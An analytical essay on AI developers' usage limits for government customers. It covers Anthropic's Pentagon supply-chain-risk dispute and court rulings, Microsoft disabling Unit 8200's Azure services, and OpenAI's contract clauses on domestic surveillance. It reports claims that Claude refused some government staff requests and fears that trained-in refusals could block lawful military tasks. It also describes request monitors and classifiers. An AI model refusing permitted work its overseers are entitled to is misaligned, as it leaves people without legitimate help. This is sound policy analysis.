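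Anthropic's exceptions seem to have grown since 2024. In February 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon over the remaining limits, its chief executive described much wider military use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's public policy still forbids battlefield management and targeting software, but it does not show which agencies may do what.

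### The dispute over police surveillance

The exceptions for foreign intelligence did not cover surveillance of Americans, and in September 2025 this became a political problem. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported complaints from two senior Trump administration officials. Anthropic had refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Its limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE.

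The refusals mattered because some contractors had no good substitute. The officials said Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work, through Amazon's government cloud. They also suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons, and of keeping the wording vague so that it could interpret the rules broadly.

The complaint about vagueness was partly fair. Anthropic's policy did not define domestic surveillance in a police context. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* quotes the wording at the time, which forbade users to track a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Police seldom ask a suspect's consent, so on a literal reading the rule would forbid even a wiretap approved by a judge. OpenAI's policy at that time forbade only the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals",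 which seemed to allow such a wiretap.

Anthropic had just rewritten its police clause. The old clause had exceptions for back-office and analytical tools, and users found it hard to tell what the company allowed. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced simpler wording that took effect on 15 September, two days before the date on Albergotti's article. It stated that the same uses remained allowed and forbidden. Because the new wording lists fewer exceptions, the company has to settle more cases by interpretation.

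The charge of political bias has less support. Albergotti describes the restriction as long-standing and gives no example of Anthropic granting another customer what it refused these contractors. He also objects more generally that an agency with Microsoft Office does not have to worry about whether it uses Excel to count weapons or pencils. That comparison works for a model that formats a report, but less well for one that reads a thousand people's messages and suggests whom to investigate, because the second model does part of the officer's job.

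An Anthropic representative told Gizmodo that the company had built Claude Gov for the intelligence agencies, and that Claude was available to all of them. The government could therefore buy Claude models for foreign intelligence but not for domestic surveillance. This distinction is hardest to apply to the FBI, because a single espionage case can be both intelligence and police work. The published terms don't settle which rule its agents should follow.

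### Microsoft and Unit 8200

AI developers have disclosed more about which uses they prohibit than about how they enforce those rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) draws on a 2023 survey of ten leading developers. All ten disclosed which uses they allowed or prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

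How much a company can see of its model's use depends partly on where the model runs. Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded copy of Llama. For models Meta hosts itself, its August 2026 terms (archived by ConductAtlas) let it keep and process customers' inputs and outputs to detect violations. A cloud company that owns the servers but promises not to look at what its customers keep on them falls between these two cases.

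On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had been using Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to store recordings of vast numbers of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Unit 8200 intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence. The report drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and from Israeli intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said the recordings had helped to prepare airstrikes in Gaza.

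In May 2025, after protests by employees, Microsoft announced that a review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the Guardian's article, it opened a second review and brought in the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the article. The evidence concerned the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

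The decision affected one unit, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and its cybersecurity work for the country. The unit seems to have been ready for it. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could withdraw its services but could not make the unit delete the recordings or stop the surveillance.

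Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, the investigators worked from the company's own records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not listen to any calls. They could tell from these records that a customer was storing an unusual amount of data and paying for AI services, but not whose voices were in the files. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which had drawn on sources that Microsoft could not consult.

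In this case a role restriction would have been easier to apply than a use restriction, though the reverse is usually true. Microsoft knew that its customer was a defence ministry, and some of its staff knew they were working with Unit 8200, but the company could not see what the recordings were. It could have enforced a rule against storing data for foreign signals intelligence units by checking its customer list. Such a rule would also have stopped the unit's legitimate work, such as listening for planned attacks, and Microsoft would have had to justify applying it to Israel's agency but not to those of other allies.

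Microsoft could not simply start reading its customers' files, because hospitals, law firms and other governments rely on the same promise of privacy. AI developers that monitor conversations with their models can see more of what their customers do than Microsoft could, at least on their ordinary services. But OpenAI accepts in its principles that in highly sensitive government settings its view of how customers use its models "may appropriately be limited".

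## What happened when a developer held its limits against the Pentagon?

Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The Pentagon nevertheless decided that the company's limits made it a danger to national security, and barred Anthropic from defence systems in March 2026. Two federal courts have since ruled differently on that decision.

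### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed, and the two sides agree on most of it. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret projects. In July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department.

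By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would pick a target and launch the strike.

The limit on weapons was a use restriction. The limit on surveillance came closer to a role restriction, because military analysts could use Claude to study foreigners but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. The surveillance limit kept a military model out of some of the domestic work that the law mostly leaves to the police.

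In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let soldiers and contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent the next three months trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He wanted the surveillance limit because he thought AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The legal worry had some basis, since agencies already buy location records without a warrant.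 Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. After the memo, Michael had little room to offer Anthropic an exception, and every other AI vendor faced the same demand.

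American forces' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January had made matters worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) mentions press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a procurement measure that excludes a vendor's products from defence systems on security grounds. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence,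 to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered the designation in a social media post. He also barred any company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

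### Two designations under two laws

The formal paperwork, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 grew out of a 2010 effort to protect military systems from tampering by hostile suppliers. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to agencies across the government. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

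Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second, so it stayed in force. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges declined because they would not manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" to spare one company a financial loss.

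| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final verb in the list of harmful acts | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Set aside, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
| Could the government act first and give notice later? | No | Yes |

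### The Pentagon's argument and Anthropic's replies

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic would disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought users had crossed one of its limits. Soldiers depending on the model could then die. Michael also warned that Claude might get worse as Anthropic added new data, and that the department would be running a "black box" that might have hidden biases or back doors.

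Michael gave several reasons for thinking Anthropic might interfere. The company insisted on limits stricter than the law. Its leaders had questioned a contractor's use of Claude during an active operation. According to Michael, they had also said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to phone Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some staff requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, in 2025.

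Anthropic answered the technical claims by saying that once it has delivered a model to a classified system, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. A delivered model also does not change by itself. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The version for national security users includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

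Anthropic pointed out that the agency in the public health incident had been using the ordinary commercial model, and said it had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop that use or had sought any say over operations beyond the usage policy.

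The government did not dispute this technical account. In court it stopped relying on the idea that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a mission and argued instead that a future version might contain a secret change that testers would miss. It said it no longer trusted Anthropic not to make such a change. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

The Pentagon has a better argument that does not depend on sabotage. A model trained to refuse certain tasks may refuse at a bad moment, and a commander under fire cannot wait for its developer to respond. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a product the military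 depends on.

This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but it does not justify everything the government did. Hegseth's post would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounting, and the government later admitted that no statute allowed such an order. Government lawyers also told Lin's court that the section 3252 designation would let a defence contractor use Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley. An agency that seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic would probably have prohibited that use first.

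### Lin's ruling

Lin decided that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. She read the definition as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them over months of polite negotiation. She reasoned that the definition would hardly limit the secretary if stubbornness over a contract could make a supplier an adversary.

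The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth had asserted that there was no such measure, but discussed no alternatives. The government told the court that not buying from Anthropic would still have left Claude inside other contractors' products. Lin replied that Michael never raised this concern in his memo, and that ordinary procurement rules can deal with subcontractors too.

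Most of her ruling concerns the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have imposed the same punishment without them.

Michael's own memo was strong evidence for Anthropic. In it, he described a "potentially manageable" negotiation that had become an unacceptable threat, partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two exclusions had been in place for two years, but no record shows anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk before the dispute reached the newspapers. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Amodei by email that "we are very close here" on the draft contract. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example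 of Anthropic.

The government replied that it had acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. But in another filing it had said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of the government's rights under the contract. Lin took this as an admission that the government would have acted even if Anthropic had accepted the term.

She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. A short reply could have corrected Michael's mistake about what Anthropic could do to a model after delivery.

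### The D.C. Circuit majority

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the statute more broadly. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile acts.

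The majority used dictionary definitions instead. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that to "manipulate" can mean to arrange or control something skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow it. Under those definitions, a developer that trains its model to refuse a task has manipulated the model to deny its use. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but thought them irrelevant, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

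Anthropic's point that it has no kill switch did not help its case. The military needs new versions of Claude as the technology improves, and Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". He added that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges therefore counted ordinary retraining as a way of manipulating the product, even though the Pentagon can test each new version and refuse to install it.

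The text partly supports this reading. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and it applied "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. But the definition would then cover every leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. However, the majority allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude, which leaves that requirement with little force.

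The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it rejected the free speech claim because it saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, which relies on the order of events. The Pentagon gave Anthropic the $200 million agreement even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only after Anthropic's final refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults, such as "virtue-signaling", because the post containing them also complained about the refusal.

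The two courts disagree about what motivated the same officials, and the difference between the statutes cannot explain that disagreement. The D.C. Circuit majority's timeline explains well why the Pentagon acted in late February, but Lin's evidence better explains why the government went so far beyond ending a contract. She also judged more of the government's conduct, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law.

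The appeals judges were also more forgiving about notice. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected the company's request for reconsideration on 3 June. The majority held that any failure to hear Anthropic sooner had done no harm, because the company had by then made its arguments and lost. It also thought the need to act quickly justified hearing the company afterwards.

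### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the statute alone, so she did not decide the free speech claim. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent, she interpreted "manipulate" in light of the words around it. Sabotage and the malicious introduction of a function are deliberate and deceptive acts, so she concluded that manipulation under this law must be too. In her view, the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

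Henderson's reading fits the list better. If any deliberate control over a product counted as manipulation, Congress would have had no reason to specify that someone must introduce an unwanted function maliciously. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that the record of Congress's debates points to a different kind of threat from the one the majority's dictionary definitions would cover.

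Under her reading, the Pentagon would have a weaker tool against a supplier that openly reserved the right to withdraw a product in wartime. It could still refuse to buy from that supplier, but it would need another power to stop its contractors from using the product in their work.

Henderson also wrote that, under the ruling, any competitor that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

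### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same panel or with all its active judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also repeats its complaints about retaliation and lack of notice, and cites the conflict with Lin's decision. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

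The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit against Lin's March injunction. At both sides' request, the court put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the two rulings on the statutes can stand together. The exclusion under section 4713 is enough to keep Anthropic out of Pentagon systems. A week after Lin's judgment, Michael announced that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports.

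Even if Anthropic later wins in court, it may not regain the Pentagon's work. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. Some parts of the government were less wary. In April White House officials were discussing joint work on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using it.

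### What a vendor with role limits now faces

Nobody in these cases disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so a vendor that insists on a role limit can always lose the contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds the risk of losing business with other defence contractors. A developer might, for example, let the Army use its model abroad but not to help police at home. That limit is narrower than Anthropic's, but the majority's reasoning did not depend on what Anthropic's limits were about, so a secretary who thought the new limit unreasonable could make the same argument.

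The ruling also matters outside the Pentagon, because the 2018 law lets the heads of other agencies exclude suppliers too. The Secretary of Homeland Security might try to use that power against a developer that refused to let ICE use its AI to search Americans' social media. The secretary would have to show a risk to national security, which may be harder for routine immigration work than for a war.

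Keeping a limit only in the contract did not protect Anthropic. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing its policy inside Pentagon systems and relied on the department to comply. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, and the dispute over the Venezuelan operation, as reasons to doubt that the model would work when needed. The majority did not have to decide whether it would treat a developer differently for writing a role limit into the contract but training its model to carry out every lawful military task.

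A narrower rule could have dealt with Michael's main fear. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. That rule would protect a unit in the field without excluding any company. But it could also prevent a developer from cutting off a military customer that broke its terms, as Microsoft cut off Unit 8200. A vendor might keep its role limit but need the offending customer's permission to enforce it.

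Neither court ruled on the legality of the surveillance that Anthropic feared, so a vendor cannot learn from the rulings what it would permit by accepting an "any lawful use" clause. The courts also did not decide whether the government could force a developer to supply a model without the developer's limits, because Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead of carrying out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

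## Can a contract clause keep a military model out of policing?

OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had refused, but its contract with the Pentagon also bars use for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". In most situations this clause only repeats rules that already bind soldiers, though it is worded like a role restriction. A separate ban on surveillance, which OpenAI announced two days later, could stop more police work than the police clause does.

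### The published terms

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes several passages from a contract for classified systems, though not the whole document. The passages published on 28 February begin with a broad permission. The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes", as long as the use fits the law, the needs of its operations and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Besides the police clause, two limits concern information about people:

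- In intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with FISA and other authorities. These include directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose".
- The Pentagon may not use the model for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The contract ties this ban to the same authorities.

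The word "private" left a gap, because agencies can buy location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework the deal. The new wording, published on 2 March, provides that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by using personal data it has bought. Axios reported at the time that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. OpenAI describes it as part of the agreement.

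OpenAI also says it was assured that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use its services without a new agreement. This is the purest role restriction of the set because it depends only on who the user is. But OpenAI quotes no contract language to support it, and the phrase "like the NSA" does not specify which other agencies are excluded.

Excluding intelligence agencies is also an imperfect way to exclude intelligence work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of its work under Title 10, as support for military operations, and some under Title 50, which covers intelligence activities. The two kinds of work can look very similar in practice. Ordinary Army and Guard units also have intelligence staff who don't belong to any intelligence agency.

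### A Guard unit helps the city police

Suppose a National Guard unit is helping a city's police after several nights of unrest. A detective gives an intelligence sergeant in the unit 40 names, a week of number-plate records and a few thousand public posts. The sergeant asks the model to work out who travelled together, who wrote about the protests and who is likely to turn up at the next one. An analyst overseas might make the same kind of request about an armed group.

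If the unit is in Title 10 status, under the president's command, the Posse Comitatus Act applies. Soldiers who used the chart to pick out cars, stop them and question the drivers would be executing the law. Both the act and the clause forbid this unless an exception applies.

The sergeant might instead only hand the chart to the detective. Courts could well treat that as indirect help, which the act allows. The Pentagon's own instruction is stricter, since it forbids putting people or vehicles under surveillance for the police. But breaching that instruction may not breach the contract, because the police clause mentions only law, while the clause on autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy". OpenAI could reply that the Pentagon's rules have the force of law because Congress ordered the Pentagon to write them, but the published text doesn't settle the point.

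If the president invokes the Insurrection Act, soldiers may do police work, and the clause then allows the sergeant's request as well.

In Title 32 status, the same sergeant answers to a governor and the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply, so the clause probably adds nothing. State law may still limit what the unit can do. "Permitted by" the act could also be read more strictly, to mean only the police work that the act exempts because the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorised it. A Title 32 unit would then need express authority that the act itself does not require, and the clause would close the loophole that presidents have used since the 1980s. Pentagon lawyers would more likely take "permitted" to mean "not forbidden".

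| Duty status and task | Existing law | What the police clause adds |
|---|---|---|
| Title 10: soldiers stop drivers named in the chart | The act forbids it | Only a possible claim for breach of contract |
| Title 10: soldiers give the chart to the police | The act may allow it, but the Pentagon's instruction probably does not | A limit, if the instruction counts as "applicable law" |
| Title 10, after the president invokes the Insurrection Act | The act allows both tasks | Nothing |
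| Title 32: either task | The act does not apply, though state law may | Probably nothing |

It is also unclear whether the contract covers a Title 32 unit. It gives permission to "the Department of War", and the published passages do not specify whether that includes soldiers under a governor's command. These passages concern classified systems, but a unit working with city police would probably use an unclassified one, for which OpenAI's terms may differ.

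### What the surveillance ban would change

The March wording does not mention duty status. Linking named residents' cars to their posts about a protest looks like "deliberate tracking", so the ban could block the sergeant's request in every row of the table, even where the law allows it. It would also apply if the plate records came from a data broker. Rewording the request, as an Army representative coached agencies to do in Los Angeles, would not avoid the ban, because it covers monitoring as well as surveillance.

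The ban is a use restriction, and in this example it does more than the clause that mentions law enforcement. But it starts with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this opening could reinforce the ban or make it conditional on existing law. She thinks the second reading fits the rest of the agreement better. If she is right, the ban allows any surveillance that the government considers lawful, and the sergeant's request is allowed again.

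Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, also criticises the word "intentionally". Suppose the sergeant asks only about threats to the unit's convoy route, and the model's answer names ten residents who have discussed blocking the road. The sergeant did not intend to watch anyone, yet the police could use the answer as a list of suspects. The published passages do not define "domestic surveillance" or specify what users must do with names that turn up this way.

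The ban might not protect a foreign student at the same protest, because "U.S. persons" usually means citizens and permanent residents. The Pentagon could also argue that making a single chart from a detective's existing file is ordinary investigation, since "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity.

A clearer clause could forbid soldiers in any duty status from using the model, or passing on its output, to help police identify or investigate people in the United States. It could list exceptions, such as a search for missing people after a flood. The sergeant could then tell whether a use was allowed without asking a lawyer. Such a clause would also prohibit some lawful uses, which the Pentagon refused to let Anthropic do.

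### Which version of the law applies?

OpenAI argues that a change in the law would not weaken its limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, replied on X that the company had intended "applicable law" to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026), the two founders of a legal technology company, argue that the published wording does not freeze the law, because "lawful" means lawful when the user acts. They rely on United States v. Winstar (1996), which grew out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Regulators had encouraged healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment, which Congress then abolished.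 The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and Howard and Versweyveld point out that the Supreme Court took this to include later statutes.

In 1871, a railway gave a couple called the Mottleys free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held that the railway could no longer honour the deal.

The Mottley case is a poor match for the sergeant because Congress had made it illegal to keep the promise in that case. A new exception to the Posse Comitatus Act would allow soldiers to do more police work but would not require them to use OpenAI's model for it, so the Pentagon could still lawfully keep a promise to use the model only within the old limits. Winstar also helps OpenAI in one respect. The banks won because the Court held that Congress was free to change the rules but the government was liable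 for breaking its promises.

Howard and Versweyveld's argument about the drafting is stronger. Parties who want to fix the law at a particular date can write a "freezing clause", and the published text has none. It dates only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (25 January 2023), not the Posse Comitatus Act or "other applicable law". They doubt that a court would enforce a freezing clause against the US government anyway, but it seems less certain that a court would refuse to enforce one that only limits what the government has bought.

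For police work, the more immediate risk is that the Pentagon rewrites its own instruction, which needs no vote in Congress.

### Remedies in government contracts

The Pentagon is the first to interpret the clause. The sergeant's superiors decide that the request is lawful, the model produces the chart, and OpenAI can object only if it finds out.

In an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and bring a claim later under the Contract Disputes Act. The remedy is normally money, and it may take months or years. But Tillipman notes that many military AI deals reportedly use Other Transaction agreements, which are flexible and meant mainly for research and prototypes. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements, so a supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed which form its contract takes. Its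 rights could also differ if soldiers use the model through another contractor's software, because that contractor's agreement with OpenAI might then govern the use.

Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that suppliers routinely restrict the government's use of their products. When an agency buys ordinary commercial software, the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. An Other Transaction agreement has no such default, so both sides have more freedom and the result depends more on bargaining power.

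She also argues that a clause that merely repeats the law has value, because it would let OpenAI claim a breach of contract when it generally could not sue over soldiers' violations of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights. This matters for the Posse Comitatus Act, which prosecutors almost never enforce, because a company would have its own grounds for objecting to illegal police work by soldiers. But the company would also have to be willing to accuse one of its largest customers of breaking the law.

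OpenAI points out that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but by then the detective would already have the chart. Termination would also take the model away from soldiers who had done nothing wrong, so OpenAI would hesitate to end the contract over one sergeant. The government might also refuse to give up the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, officials would have used "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. The June 2026 presidential memo on disabling military models may now give the government a formal way to refuse.

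### OpenAI's technical safeguards

OpenAI does not rely on the contract alone. The model runs only in the cloud, so the Pentagon doesn't receive a copy to run on its own devices. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack and can update the classifiers that check how people use the model. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that users respect its limits.

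These are better safeguards than a lawsuit because they could stop the sergeant's request before the model answers it. Anthropic had no comparable access to Claude inside Pentagon systems. But OpenAI designed its safeguards around three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Police work is not on the list, and surveillance of 40 people may not count as "mass". It would also be hard for a classifier to distinguish Title 10 from Title 32 status, since the sergeant's request would read the same in both.

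Outsiders know little about how OpenAI's safety stack works in practice. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, criticises OpenAI for disclosing too little for others to evaluate it. The lawyer doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

### When the safety stack blocks a lawful request

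Suppose the sergeant is in Title 32 status and state law allows the chart, but OpenAI's classifier blocks it as domestic surveillance. The sergeant's commander replies that the contract permits all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision controls in such a case, and the published passages don't specify this.

OpenAI could point to its discretion over the safety stack and the words "well-established safety and oversight protocols" in the permission. If those protocols include OpenAI's own, the permission never covered the blocked request. Howard and Versweyveld think the military could claim the right to set the protocols. The Pentagon could add that it told officials in its January AI strategy to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy isn't part of the published contract, but it shows what the department thought it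 was buying.

Tillipman observes that if OpenAI has the discretion it claims, it may have more practical control over military use than Anthropic asked for. Anthropic wanted two written exceptions, while OpenAI could change what the model refuses by updating a classifier. It is hard to see why the Pentagon would accept this after treating Anthropic's exceptions as a security threat, unless it expected to win any dispute.

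Altman's remarks to employees in early March, quoted by Tillipman, suggest that OpenAI was not relying on a contractual right. He told them, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If so, a blocked request may never lead to a legal dispute, because the user can switch to another company's model.

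### The Pentagon's other suppliers

By May the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives for classified work. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (Curry, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as model suppliers, but Amazon and Microsoft as suppliers of computing infrastructure.

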